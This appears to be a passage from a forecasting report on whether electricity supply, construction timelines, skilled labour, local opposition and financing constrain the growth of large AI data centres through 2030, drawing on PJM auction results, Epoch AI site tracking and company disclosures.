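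Equipment causes further delay. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie estimated in mid-2025 that buyers waited 128 weeks on average for a large power transformer and 144 weeks for the type that connects a power plant to the grid. With a 128-week wait, a utility that ordered a large power transformer at the end of 2026 would receive it in mid-2029. Developers can shorten the wait by ordering before they have chosen a site or by taking over a factory's existing connection. A company that runs its own generators on site also needs less from the utility.

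Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026) argues that the United States has enough electricity but struggles to get it to data centres. PJM's modelling partly supports this, showing that late transmission upgrades have reduced the power that can flow into parts of the Mid-Atlantic region and into the territory of Dominion, the utility that serves northern Virginia. In Ohio, the utility AEP paused new data centre connections, according to *These Data Centers Are Getting Really, Really Big*. The International Energy Agency warned in 2025 that grid constraints could delay about a fifth of the data centre projects planned worldwide.

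### What the PJM shortage means

In July 2026 PJM bought capacity for the year starting in June 2028 and fell 6,831 megawatts short, or 4.4% below what it needed. Its reserve margin, the spare capacity above forecast peak demand, was 14.7%, against a target of 20.6% meant to limit supply shortfalls to one in ten years. Missing the target doesn't necessarily mean blackouts, according to PJM (2026), but the operator would have to run the grid with smaller reserves and more risk.

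The price in PJM's July capacity auction reached the regulatory maximum of $325 per megawatt per day. According to EUCI, it was only $28.92 for 2024–2025, the last auction year before the surge in data centre demand affected the results. Yet new and upgraded plants contributed only 525 megawatts of accredited capacity in July, down from 2,668 two auctions earlier. By PJM's formula, that is enough for about 560 megawatts of new demand, roughly half of what one of today's largest AI data centres needs.

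The cost of building a power plant explains much of the weak response. A price of $325 per megawatt per day comes to $118,625 a year. An efficient new gas plant costs about $3 million per megawatt, so the auction pays about 4% of the construction cost, and only for one year. The owner also earns money from selling electricity, but future prices are uncertain. Without the cap, the auction would have cleared at about $555 a day. An analyst at BNP Paribas doubted that even this would get new gas plants built. PJM's chief operating officer defended the cap, saying developers couldn't build in time to benefit from a higher price.

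The size of the shortage depends on which planned data centres PJM expects to be built. It had planned to buy about 6,800 megawatts of extra capacity in an emergency "backstop" auction. *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (Howland, 2026) reports that analysts at Jefferies thought the purchase could shrink to 630 megawatts after utilities lowered their forecasts for large customers. Forecasts had already fallen once, when PJM began to require evidence that customers were committed. The R Street Institute's *A Tale of Two Electricity Forecasts* took that drop as a sign that the check was working. In November, state consumer advocates and PJM's market monitor asked PJM to postpone the next base capacity auction until it removed data centres from the forecast, according to *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction* (Howland, 2026).

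PJM's methods are also in dispute. Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) rebuilt the model that PJM uses to decide how much capacity to buy in *$12B of US ratepayers' money wasted on a modeling mistake*. They estimate that errors in PJM's model have cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. If they are right, the shortage is smaller than the model indicates. But a falling demand forecast isn't always good news for AI companies. Some of the data centres no longer in the forecast were probably duplicates, while others may have dropped out because they couldn't get power soon enough, and the forecast alone doesn't show which.

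Regulators have struggled over who should bear the shortage. In January PJM's board proposed a fast track for data centres that bring their own new generation, and rules for cutting off those that don't (Utility Dive). The detailed plan would have let new sites connect without extra supply if they agreed to lose power first when the grid ran short (Marcellus Drilling News, *Strike Two*, 2026). The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees interstate electricity markets, rejected most of the plan in October, finding that it intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*, 2026). FERC had also approved only part of the backstop auction because of concerns about who would pay, and PJM postponed the auction (Howland, *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’*, 2026).

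Texas avoided the dispute over state authority because its own legislature passed a law in 2025 requiring large new customers to reduce their demand in grid emergencies. PJM has to reach agreement with 13 states, so a data centre there may wait longer for the same arrangement.

### Why AI companies can pay so much for power

Electricity is a small part of the cost of AI computing. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt of servers costs $44 billion, including $30 billion for computing hardware and $14 billion for the building and other equipment. If the hardware lasts five years and the rest lasts 15, that comes to about $6.9 billion a year. Cooling and other losses add 20% to the servers' demand, so the site draws 1.2 gigawatts, or 10.5 terawatt-hours a year. At $67 a megawatt-hour, the middle of the forward prices that Power Magazine gives for 2027–2029, the energy costs $704 million a year.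 PJM's capacity charge adds $142 million.

| Annual cost | Normal power price | Doubled | Quadrupled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing hardware | $6.0 billion | $6.0 billion | $6.0 billion |
| Building and other equipment | $0.9 billion | $0.9 billion | $0.9 billion |
| Electricity | $0.85 billion | $1.7 billion | $3.4 billion |
| Total | $7.8 billion | $8.6 billion | $10.3 billion |
| Electricity's share | 11% | 20% | 33% |

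Doubling the price of electricity raises the total by 11%, or by about 7% in Patel's calculation for an H100. The table leaves out interest, staff and the charge for delivering power over local lines. Interest would make electricity's share smaller and delivery charges would make it larger, but neither would change the conclusion much.

If a company already has its chips but no power, the chips lose $6 billion of their value in a year, so it would do better to pay up to about eight times the normal electricity price than to leave them idle. A company that hasn't yet bought chips can avoid this loss by delaying the order, though it gives up a year of revenue and falls behind its rivals.

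At $3,000 per kilowatt, 1.2 gigawatts of new gas generation costs $3.6 billion. An ordinary investor has to recover that from uncertain electricity prices and one-year capacity payments, but for the owner of a $44 billion data centre project, it adds 8% to the total. AI companies can therefore pay for plants that investors wouldn't build on the revenue from PJM's auction. This may be why developers told PJM they were interested in more than 130 gigawatts of direct contracts with data centres.

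### Buying around the grid

Most companies that generate their own power use natural gas. xAI finished its 140-megawatt Colossus site in 122 days partly by installing turbines beside it. Meta raised the planned size of the gas plant at its Prometheus site from 400 to 700 megawatts, according to *These Data Centers Are Getting Really, Really Big*. The article also reported that the backlog for gas turbines stretched into the early 2030s. That fits GE Vernova's figures. The company, one of the three main makers of large turbines, had about 80 gigawatts on order or reserved at the end of 2025 and planned to produce about 20 a year. Small mobile turbines arrive much sooner than large ones but burn more fuel per unit of electricity.

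Buyers can also avoid the queue for turbines by using reciprocating engines or fuel cells. The engines, which are also made for ships and power stations, come from different factories. Fuel cells make electricity from gas by a chemical reaction instead of burning it. Bloom Energy, the main American supplier, said in July 2025 that it could power an entire Oracle data centre with them within 90 days. It planned to have the capacity to make 2 gigawatts of fuel cells a year by the end of 2026, enough for one or two of the largest sites. Patel puts the cost of these alternatives at more than twice that of the most efficient gas turbines. At $7,000 per kilowatt, for example, 1.2 gigawatts would cost $8.4 billion, which is 19% of the price of the data centre but less than the loss from two years of idle chips.

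A site that generates all its own power also needs spare generators, because it can't fall back on the grid when one fails. If the site needs a third more capacity than it uses, the gas plant in the previous example costs $4.8 billion instead of $3.6 billion. Many developers therefore plan to rely on on-site generation only until the utility can connect them. After that, they can keep the generators as backup or sell power to the grid when supply is short.

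Batteries usually run down after a few hours, so they can cover a daily peak in demand but not a week of cold weather. At an assumed $250 per kilowatt-hour, four hours of storage for 1.2 gigawatts would cost $1.2 billion. A utility might connect a site years earlier if batteries let the site stop drawing power when the grid is most strained. Powering a site with solar panels and batteries takes far more equipment. Panels in Texas produce about a fifth of their maximum output on average, so a site drawing one gigawatt would need about 5 gigawatts of panels. It would also need about 18 gigawatt-hours of storage to run through most nights.

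Nuclear plants run day and night, but few are available. American Experiment's *Boom or bust?* describes Microsoft's agreement to help reopen Three Mile Island Unit 1 in Pennsylvania. The owner, Constellation, expected to spend about $1.6 billion to restore 835 megawatts, or roughly $1,900 per kilowatt, and later moved the planned restart up to 2027. That is cheaper than a new gas plant, but only a handful of closed American reactors are fit to restart. Gayed's *FERC Told PJM You Cannot Curtail Your Way Out of a Shortage* (2026) reports that Google made a deal with Constellation in October 2026 for another 890 megawatts of new nuclear supply. Unlike these deals, a contract for the output of a plant that is already running leaves less power for other customers.

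Data centres next to power plants need rules for the backup power they take from the grid. FERC ordered PJM to offer these customers a choice of transmission services, according to Certrec's *FERC Directs Nation’s Largest Grid Operator to Create New Rules*. In April 2026, however, FERC told PJM to redesign the arrangements, Energy Central reported. A developer can therefore have a generator and a site without knowing what its grid connection will cost.

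The cheapest option may be to use less power for a few hours a year. Ostrovsky reports that if data centres cut their annual consumption by 0.25%, by partly shutting down at peak times, the American grid could supply 76 gigawatts of them from its existing spare capacity. The Council on Foreign Relations' *America May Not Need a Massive Energy Build-Out* describes a Duke University study with the same conclusion. That cut equals 22 hours a year at full power. Based on the costs in the table, losing those hours would cost a one-gigawatt site about $20 million, compared with PJM's capacity charge of $142 million.

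Despite such large savings, developers may be reluctant to cut demand because they can't easily pause a service that customers are using, although they can pause a training run by saving its state and restarting later. They also worry that 22 hours of cuts could become 200 in a bad year. Some can already reduce their demand on the grid by running the diesel generators that data centres keep for emergencies. During a cold spell in January 2026, the Department of Energy's *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)* (2026) order allowed PJM to call on those generators as a last resort, for less than a week. FERC's October decision delays a permanent arrangement in the region where it would help most. The estimate of 76 gigawatts also covers the whole country and doesn't account for whether local lines can carry the power to a given site.

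### Where extra money stops helping

An AI company that outbids a utility for a turbine only passes the delay on to the utility. Turbine makers are wary of expanding because a boom in gas plants ended abruptly in the early 2000s and left their factories short of orders. Like TSMC, they want long commitments before they add capacity. Buyers can use other kinds of generator, but transformers are harder to avoid because every grid-connected site and every large power plant needs them.

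Air pollution limits how many sites can copy xAI. The company installed its Memphis turbines quickly and reportedly without pollution controls. Nitrogen dioxide, which aggravates lung disease, then rose sharply in nearby neighbourhoods, according to a University of Tennessee analysis cited by Ostrovsky. A developer that gets permits first and fits the controls will take longer than xAI's 122 days, and regulators may refuse permits near cities with poor air. Remote sites face less opposition but may lack a gas pipeline.

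Household bills are the larger political risk. Every buyer in a capacity auction faces the same price, so when data centres push it up, other customers pay more. *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (Howland, 2026) reports that PJM's market monitor attributed to data centres $6.3 billion of the July auction's $16.4 billion cost, and nearly half of the $63.6 billion total for the last four auctions. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta could easily pay $6.3 billion, which is 3% of what they together spent on capital equipment in a single quarter, but auction rules spread most of the increase over other customers.

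The effect on bills varies by region. Ostrovsky notes that states with many data centres, including Virginia, often had smaller price increases than the national average between 2020 and 2025, because utilities could spread the fixed costs of their networks over more sales. Wholesale prices in PJM's region then rose 76% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, and the market monitor blamed data centres for up to a quarter of the increase. Texas also gained many data centres, but its prices rose much less. It relies less on demand forecasts to set prices, which supports the critics who blame PJM's methods.

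Politicians have acted before that argument is settled. The governors of PJM's states backed the price cap, which saved customers about $13.3 billion in the July auction but reduced the reward for building power plants. In October the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Supports FERC’s Call for PJM to Protect Ratepayers* (2026) urged PJM to make large new users pay for the generation and equipment they need. AI companies could afford this, and it might speed up construction by removing the main public objection. A rule that barred connections until new plants were running would do more harm, because the companies couldn't pay to skip the wait.

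### How large one site can get, and how far splitting a run helps

Despite these obstacles, the record power capacity for a single AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, Epoch AI reported in September 2026. This counts IT power, which covers computing hardware but not cooling. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) put New Carlisle first in November at 1,037 megawatts, followed by Colossus 2 at 946 and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, at 824. The New Carlisle site was farmland in early 2024. About 80% of these capacity estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

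Sites already under construction suggest a slower pace. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the largest that Epoch AI expects, should reach 2,263 megawatts in the second quarter of 2028. If the record kept doubling every ten months, it would reach about 3,600 megawatts by then. An increase from 1,037 to 2,263 megawatts in 18 months means doubling about every 16 months. Epoch AI counts a planned site only after construction starts, so a faster project could still appear.

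| Doubling time | Largest site in mid-2030 |
|---|---|
| 10 months | about 20 gigawatts |
| 16 months | about 7 gigawatts |

Even the slower pace would provide one site large enough for the target run. But a 7-gigawatt site would need as much power as the largest American power plant can generate. A developer that can't get that much power in one place can split the run across sites.

In the usual method, each site holds a full copy of the model and processes part of every batch of data. The sites then average the changes they have calculated and apply the same update. The model for the target run has 41 trillion parameters, so at two bytes each, one set of changes is 82 terabytes, or 656 terabits. When twelve sites pass the data round a ring, each sends nearly twice that amount, about 1,200 terabits. The run makes an update every 0.93 seconds, so each link has to carry about 1,300 terabits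 a second. If a pair of optical fibres carries 25 terabits a second, each link needs about 52 pairs, and long-distance cables can hold hundreds. The cost is modest compared with that of the chips, provided that the sites can send data while they are still computing.

Epoch AI has outlined a 10-gigawatt training run split across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. Each site would need about 830 megawatts, less than New Carlisle has today. Projections for the largest run in 2030 go up to 16 gigawatts, or 1.3 gigawatts at each of a dozen sites. Epoch AI still expects developers to build multi-gigawatt sites first, because one large site is simpler to run.

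Splitting a training run across sites relieves a shortage of grid connections, because a developer can use the spare power in each region. It doesn't reduce the total power the run needs, and it requires at least as many transformers. If all twelve sites were in PJM's territory, they would add as much to its peak as one large site with the same total demand. Some companies propose data centres in orbit, powered by near-constant sunlight, but a forecast to 2030 should give them very little weight.

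### Whether power will block scaling

Ostrovsky thinks American power supply will probably keep up with data centres. Electricity prices have been roughly flat since the early 2000s after inflation, so generation has failed to grow more because demand was lacking than because the country couldn't build. On this view, companies that can afford the chips can also afford to power them. TSMC's inspections of American sites in 2026 support this view, as does the growth at Abilene, where Epoch AI counted 0.3 gigawatts in operation in April and more than 0.8 in November.

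Organisations responsible for grid reliability are much more worried. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets standards for the grid, expects peak summer demand to grow by more than 224 gigawatts in ten years, 69% more growth than it projected a year earlier (Fortune, 2026). The grid operator PJM expects data centres alone to add as much as 70 gigawatts of demand in its region by 2038 (Howland, 2026). In a July letter to members, its board described a "deteriorating resource adequacy outlook" (PJM, 2026). CSIS's *The Rise of "Watt's Law"* goes further and calls power "the significant binding constraint on AI progress".

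The two sides are partly answering different questions. A grid operator has to supply every customer during the worst hours of the year, and it can fail to do so while data centres keep running. An AI company needs only enough power for its own sites, and can get it by paying more, moving to another region or generating its own. PJM's shortage is therefore strong evidence of risk to the region's customers but weaker evidence that frontier training will stop. CSIS's claim is hard to reconcile with the shortage of memory and packaging in 2026.

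Power could still slow the growth of AI computing as a whole. One 6-gigawatt training run needs only a few exceptional sites, whose owners can get the turbines available soonest and the best grid connections. Raising American AI demand to 100 gigawatts would require building at dozens of sites after the easiest ones are taken. A forecaster should treat power mainly as a cause of delay at particular sites when assessing the 2030 target, but give it more weight when estimating total capacity, especially if PJM's next auctions again attract only a few hundred megawatts of new supply while demand keeps growing.

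## How to test whether data centres can be built in time

By September 2026 Meta had finished three of the nine buildings at Hyperion, its largest data centre project, in rural Louisiana. According to Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion*, they will probably run no chips until the end of 2028, because the gas-fired plants that will power them aren't due before then. A data centre opens only when the last of its parts is ready, so a forecaster should date each part separately:

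opening date = latest of (building, power, chips) + time for testing

### The stages of a gigawatt project

A developer buys land, arranges a power supply and applies for permits, including an air-quality permit for its diesel backup generators. Builders clear the ground, put up the shell (the frame and roof) of each building, and install cooling and electrical equipment. Technicians then bring in racks of chips, connect them and test the system.

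| Stage | Time taken | How money can shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| Permits | Months to years | Apply before the financing is complete, or buy a site that already has permits |
| Power | 2–3 years for a large new power plant | Buy a site with a connection, or install small generators |
| Land clearing to finished roof | About 11 months at New Carlisle, up to 16 at Hyperion | Hire more crews and put up several buildings at once |
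| Finished roof to first operation | About 5 months | Order prefabricated equipment and add shifts |
| Chip installation (part of the previous stage) | About 3 months for 50,000 chips at Abilene | Start before the building is complete |

By default, Epoch AI assumes five months from roof to operation when it has no better evidence, and it moves the date later if no cooling or power equipment has appeared by then. For OpenAI's planned site in Shackelford County, Texas, it allows six months after builders finish.

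Parallel work saves the most time. At OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, the first building took 16 months from land clearing to full operation, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*. At that pace, putting up the campus's eight buildings one after another would take more than ten years. The builders overlapped the work, and Epoch AI estimates that the last two buildings opened around the start of November 2026, 29 months after work began. OpenAI could also run chips in the first building while construction continued on the others.

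Starting with a site that already has buildings or power equipment also saves time. xAI put its first Colossus data centre in an idle factory, and Meta's Prometheus began as a conventional data centre in 2017 before the company redesigned it for AI in early 2025, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026). Abilene already had a 200-megawatt substation, built in 2022, which could power the first two buildings while workers built a larger substation. Few such sites exist, and most were designed for loads much smaller than a gigawatt.

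Money does less to speed up permits. American federal environmental reviews took about four and a half years on average between 2010 and 2018, Epoch AI notes, although most data centres on private land avoid them. A developer can pay for better lawyers and cleaner generators but can't pay a regulator for approval, though it may be able to choose which regulator decides. xAI put the turbines for Colossus 2 just across the state line in Mississippi, possibly to get faster approval, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*.

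### What satellites can show

Companies rarely publish construction progress, so Epoch AI tracks it from satellite images, permits and company statements. Its researchers look for three features that distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse: large cooling units, rows of backup generators and a substation. Epoch AI then estimates the site's power from its cooling equipment, since nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat:

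IT power = capacity of one cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. At one building on Google's campus in Omaha, Nebraska, researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. They used their model to estimate a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly what a permit implied. To convert power into computing capacity, they estimate which chips the owner was installing at the time.

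The method can fail badly when researchers misidentify the equipment. Epoch AI first calculated 1.5 gigawatts for a single building at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin because it mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Amazon's standard buildings are harder to measure because they have no obvious fans outside. Opening dates are also partly guesswork. At Abilene, the researchers judged that two buildings weren't yet fully running, in part because fewer cars were parked beside them than beside the first two.

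Company statements can be used to check outside estimates of data centre capacity. On 10 September 2026 Oracle, which owns the chips at Abilene, said it had delivered six of the eight buildings, with 618 megawatts in total. That averages 103 megawatts per building, the figure Epoch AI was already using.

Epoch AI's data centre database covered 13 American sites in November 2025, with about 15% of the world's AI computing capacity. In December 2026 it covered an estimated 46%, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The database is more complete for the largest sites, which are hard to hide, than for the many smaller ones. It also leaves out projects that haven't broken ground but could open in 2029 or 2030.

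### The record for a single site

The record for computing capacity at one site has passed between four companies since Colossus 1 opened, doubling every seven months by Epoch AI's count:

| Date | Largest site | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 (xAI) | 100,000 |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle (Amazon) | 300,000 |
| October 2025 | Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | 370,000 |
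| March 2026 | New Carlisle (Amazon) | 690,000 |
| May 2026 | Prometheus (Meta) | 760,000 |
| November 2026 | Colossus 2 (xAI) | 1.5 million |

The trend is based on only ten observations. When Epoch AI randomly varied the capacities and dates within their likely errors, estimated annual growth ranged from 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold, with a central estimate of 3.3-fold.

In June 2026, Epoch AI expected no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. It expected growth to then catch up with the trend as two much larger sites opened. One, in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, would open in November 2027 with 3.5 million H100-equivalents, and the other, Hyperion, would open in January 2028 with 3.7 million. Hyperion, which accounted for half of that expected catch-up, has since been delayed. Epoch AI now expects it to open with 2.8 million at the end of 2028 and reach 5.2 million a year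 later.

The largest site due before then is Fairwater in Wisconsin, which should have about 5 million H100-equivalents when Microsoft completes it. If Microsoft finishes in mid-2028, the record will have grown about 2.2-fold a year from November 2026. At the old rate, the record would have reached roughly 9 million by that date.

### Promised dates and delivered dates

In November 2025 Epoch AI forecast when several sites would reach one gigawatt of total power, including cooling and other losses. It based the dates on permits, company disclosures and visible progress. A year later, a forecaster can compare the forecast dates with what the companies delivered.

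| Site | Forecast in November 2025 | Outcome or newer forecast |
|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | 1 gigawatt in January 2026 | About March 2026 |
| Colossus 2 | 1 gigawatt in February 2026 | Between April and August 2026 |
| Prometheus | 1 gigawatt in May 2026 | Still below 1 gigawatt in November 2026 |
| Abilene | 1 gigawatt in July 2026 | Between September and November 2026 |
| Hyperion | First phase in January 2028 | End of 2028 |

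The outcomes are approximate because Epoch AI now reports IT power, and total power is usually 1.2 to 1.4 times as high. Prometheus had 676 megawatts of IT power in Epoch AI's latest ranking, so its total was at most about 950 megawatts. Epoch AI had expected Microsoft's site in Fayetteville, Georgia, a borderline case, to reach a gigawatt in March, but it ranked below Prometheus.

All five sites due to reach a gigawatt in 2026 were late, typically by about four months, even though the forecasts were made only two to eight months ahead, when most of the construction was already visible from above. Hyperion's first phase, forecast more than two years ahead, has slipped by almost a year. Forecasts for sites where construction hasn't started should allow for even longer delays.

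These delays are small beside the growth in capacity. Colossus 2 took at most 18 months to pass a gigawatt, compared with the 12 that xAI had projected. That is still fast for its size, since the sites Epoch AI tracked in 2025 took, or were expected to take, up to 3.6 years. Abilene probably met its original public schedule, which was to complete a 1.2-gigawatt campus in 2026, according to heise online's *OpenAI, Oracle and Meta in the race for the largest gigawatt supercomputers*. The campus would meet that schedule if its last two buildings opened when Epoch AI estimates, but Oracle gave no date for them in September.

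Company announcements can make construction look faster than it was. According to DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025), Amazon started building at New Carlisle in September 2024, had seven buildings running within seven months and made the campus "fully operational" in October 2025. But Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* records land clearing from February 2024 and the seven buildings in operation by June 2025, 16 months later. The campus has also grown from about 300,000 to more than 800,000 H100-equivalents since Amazon called it fully operational, and Amazon plans to double it again. Before comparing build times, a forecaster needs to check what start date each company used and how much of the site its claim covered.

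### Microsoft's late capacity

The clearest recent case of construction delays holding up spending is Microsoft's $5 billion cut to its 2026 spending forecast in October. Fitzgerald quotes the company blaming delayed "third party capacity deliveries". 金融界's *部分GPU算力合同延期，微软下调2026年资本开支预期至1700亿美元* (2026) reports that some contracts for computing capacity slipped into the first half of 2027, when Microsoft expects its spending to grow faster.

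Permit problems can hold up deliveries even when the supplier has a contract and the customer has the money. In September 2025, Nebius agreed to supply Microsoft with computing capacity from a site in New Jersey for $17.4 billion. Seven of the nine planned deliveries depend on a 400-megawatt gas plant on the site, which cannot run without an air permit. Nebius has struggled to get one, according to the data provider Cleanview.

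The other supplier, IREN, postponed a revenue target from the end of 2026 to January or February 2027. It blamed its suppliers' schedules and a customer's design revision, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Reports $45.2 Billion in Capital Spending and Delayed Capacity Deliveries* (2026). IREN didn't name the customer, but CNBC reported that Microsoft had asked it for better networking equipment. If so, the buyer caused part of the delay by changing its order. AI data centres are prone to such changes because a design can go out of date before the building opens.

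The $5 billion cut is about 3% of Microsoft's budget. Epoch AI estimates a cost of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, so $5 billion would pay for about 130 megawatts, slightly more than one building at Abilene. Microsoft expects to spend the money a few months later, so the cut is evidence of late deliveries rather than a halt.

*微软下调全年资本支出预期，投资Anthropic获益32亿美元* (陆, 2026) reports that Microsoft had made a larger cut three months earlier, in July, lowering its capital spending forecast from $190 billion to $175 billion because it expected more of its data centre leases to be operating leases instead of finance leases. Operating leases don't count as capital spending, so Microsoft could use the same buildings and report less spending. Because this cut had nothing to do with construction, adding the two cuts together would overstate the construction delay fourfold.

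### Why larger projects may slow growth

Epoch AI argued in 2025 that longer lead times would cause a delay in computing capacity that keeps growing, unlike the one-time delay from a late building. A thousandfold increase in capacity would cost at least a thousand times as much, and nobody knows what it would earn. Investors therefore prefer to pay for a smaller increase first, see what the resulting models earn, and then decide on the next. If each project takes longer than the last, they wait longer each time for that evidence.

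Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025 and that the total was growing about 2.2-fold a year. Reaching $1 trillion requires a 67-fold increase:

log(67) ÷ log(2.2) ≈ 5.3 years

That gives a date in late 2030, before allowing for the extra year of lead time with every tenfold increase. A 2.2-fold increase is about a third of a tenfold one on a logarithmic scale, so each step takes about a third of a year longer than the step before. The first takes 1 year, the second 1.34 and the fifth 2.37. This simplified version comes close to Epoch AI's result:

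| Value of OpenAI's compute | Steady growth of 2.2× a year | Growth with longer lead times |
|---|---|---|
| $15 billion | mid-2025 | mid-2025 |
| $33 billion | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| $73 billion | mid-2027 | late 2027 |
| $160 billion | mid-2028 | mid-2029 |
| $350 billion | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| $770 billion | mid-2030 | late 2033 |
| $1 trillion | late 2030 | late 2034 |

The delay is longer than the roughly two years one might expect from a 67-fold increase, because each step runs late and the next cannot start until it is finished.

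The result depends heavily on the assumption that each tenfold increase adds a year. Epoch AI thought it might add as little as four months, which would mean OpenAI reaches $1 trillion in early 2032. xAI's two sites fit the longer estimate. Colossus 1 opened with 100,000 H100-equivalents after four months, and Colossus 2 had eleven times as many after at most 18 months. But these are only two projects, and Colossus 1 had an unusual head start.

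Epoch AI raised other doubts about its own argument. Investors may not need to wait for a finished product if better tests can show earlier what a model will be worth. Developers can apply for permits before they have funding, and a government that treated AI as a national emergency could pay for several stages at once. Robots might eventually speed up construction. Epoch AI still expected a slowdown but admitted it had little evidence on how much time extra money can save. Its argument also applies to a developer's total compute, so training runs could keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two if developers gave them a larger share.

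Spending has not slowed since then. Hyperscalers' capital spending grew faster than its long-run trend in 2026, and OpenAI planned to triple its compute spending, after 2.2-fold growth that Epoch AI measured a year earlier. These figures are a weak test because they measure payments rather than finished capacity, and because the table shows almost no delay before late 2027.

Buyers' behaviour is stronger evidence against the argument. Google's purchase commitments and Amazon's advance sales of cloud capacity both run years ahead, so neither company is waiting to see how well this year's models do before ordering more equipment. If projects overlap in this way, a longer lead time delays the first large site but needn't reduce the growth rate afterwards, just as the later buildings at Abilene didn't each take another 16 months. But buyers would have to decide how much to order several years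 ahead, which makes an expensive mistake more likely. A fall in AI revenue could then bring back the caution that Epoch AI assumed.

### Workers

The company SynMax estimated from satellite images that nearly 40% of American data centre projects due in 2026 were running more than three months late. Random Chaos' *Satellite imagery shows 40% of US AI data centers will miss 2026* (2026), which summarises an Ars Technica report, says that industry executives blamed shortages of electricians, pipe fitters and other skilled workers. The 40% figure covers many ordinary projects as well as the largest AI sites, whose owners can pay more for scarce workers, but it is consistent with the delays at the sites Epoch AI tracks.

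Meta has raised the planned size of Hyperion, its data centre project in north Louisiana, to 5 gigawatts of IT capacity, and the state's development agency expects 7,500 construction jobs, according to Opportunity Louisiana's *Meta Commits More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project*. Rural Louisiana has few spare electricians, so contractors must bring workers in and house them.

A company that raises pay attracts workers from other projects within weeks, but the total number of electricians grows much more slowly because an American apprenticeship usually takes four to five years. Someone who starts training at the end of 2026 will qualify around 2031. Until then, developers can get more done with existing workers by assembling electrical and cooling systems in factories, where crews work faster and can serve many sites. Epoch AI's lead-time estimates leave out the time needed to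 train workers, so they may be too optimistic if the shortage gets worse.

### Local opposition

Residents object to data centres because of noise, water use, pollution and electricity bills, and local governments can stop a project before it starts. The planning commission in Wilmington, Ohio, set aside an Amazon proposal over "unanswered questions", GlobeSt reports. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* reports that Lordstown, also in Ohio, banned future data centres after OpenAI and SoftBank had begun one there, and that OpenAI's site in Michigan has also met opposition.

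States can block infrastructure that a site needs even when the site has approval. New Mexico stopped a gas pipeline meant to fuel a 2.45-gigawatt power plant for another of OpenAI's data centres. Cleanview's satellite analysis suggests the data centre will probably miss its 2027 opening date.

So far, local opposition has relocated projects more than it has reduced their number. Companies proposed 84 data centres of more than 100 megawatts worldwide in the first half of 2026, a combined capacity of at least 8.4 gigawatts, according to Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers 1H26* (2026). The number of proposals remained at historic levels despite growing local resistance and new legislation. However, proposals cost little, and many of these data centres will never be built. Vincent (2026), in *Reports*, also describes construction still accelerating while worker shortages and community resistance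 grow.

A local ban wastes the time a developer has already spent on the site, perhaps a year or two of planning. Bans do more damage if many places adopt them together, because developers then compete for the remaining sites and the workers near them. Statewide limits matter most, especially in states such as Texas and Ohio where companies have concentrated their largest projects. When one company loses a site, a rival can build there instead, leaving total capacity unchanged. For example, OpenAI pulled out of an expansion at Abilene, and Microsoft is now building there.

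### Working back from 2030

A developer that wants to finish a 150-day training run by the end of 2030 needs its data centres running by early August. If a new campus takes 29 months, as Abilene did, and opens four months late, builders have to clear the land by November 2027. A project as slow as Hyperion, which should take five years from land clearing to full capacity, would have had to start in 2025.

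OpenAI is a useful example because many of its sites are already under construction. Abilene has 1 million H100-equivalents, Epoch AI expects Shackelford to have 3.6 million by November 2028, and Fairwater in Wisconsin, which OpenAI shares with Microsoft, should have about 5 million. Together they would provide 9.6 million, which is about half of the 19.3 million needed to complete a run of 2×10²⁹ FLOP in 150 days, and nearly the 10.7 million needed to do it in nine months.

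At Hyperion's projected 2.5 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt, the other 9.7 million would need about 3.8 gigawatts, or five more campuses the size of Abilene. OpenAI's partners have already started building some of the capacity needed by 2027 at several other sites, including ones in Michigan, Wisconsin and New Mexico, though the New Mexico site may still have to wait for its gas supply.

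## How to test whether the spending can be financed

Google's parent company, Alphabet, made a profit of $26.2 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but its businesses generated $42.3 billion in cash and it spent $51.4 billion on property and equipment (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*). Companies in this position need outside money. A forecaster has to estimate how large the gap will become, who will fund it, and how much revenue the new data centres must earn to repay them.

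### Cash from operations

Free cash flow is the cash a company has left after paying for its equipment:

free cash flow = operating cash flow − capital expenditure

Profit is a poor test of whether a company can finance its spending, because accountants spread the cost of equipment over its useful life as depreciation. Alphabet paid $51.4 billion at once for its third-quarter purchases. If 65% of that went on servers that last six years and the rest on buildings that last 20, the purchases would reduce its profit by only about $1.6 billion in each later quarter. Profit eventually reflects the full cost as these charges accumulate. Alphabet's total depreciation was $8.4 billion in the third quarter, up 49% on a year earlier.

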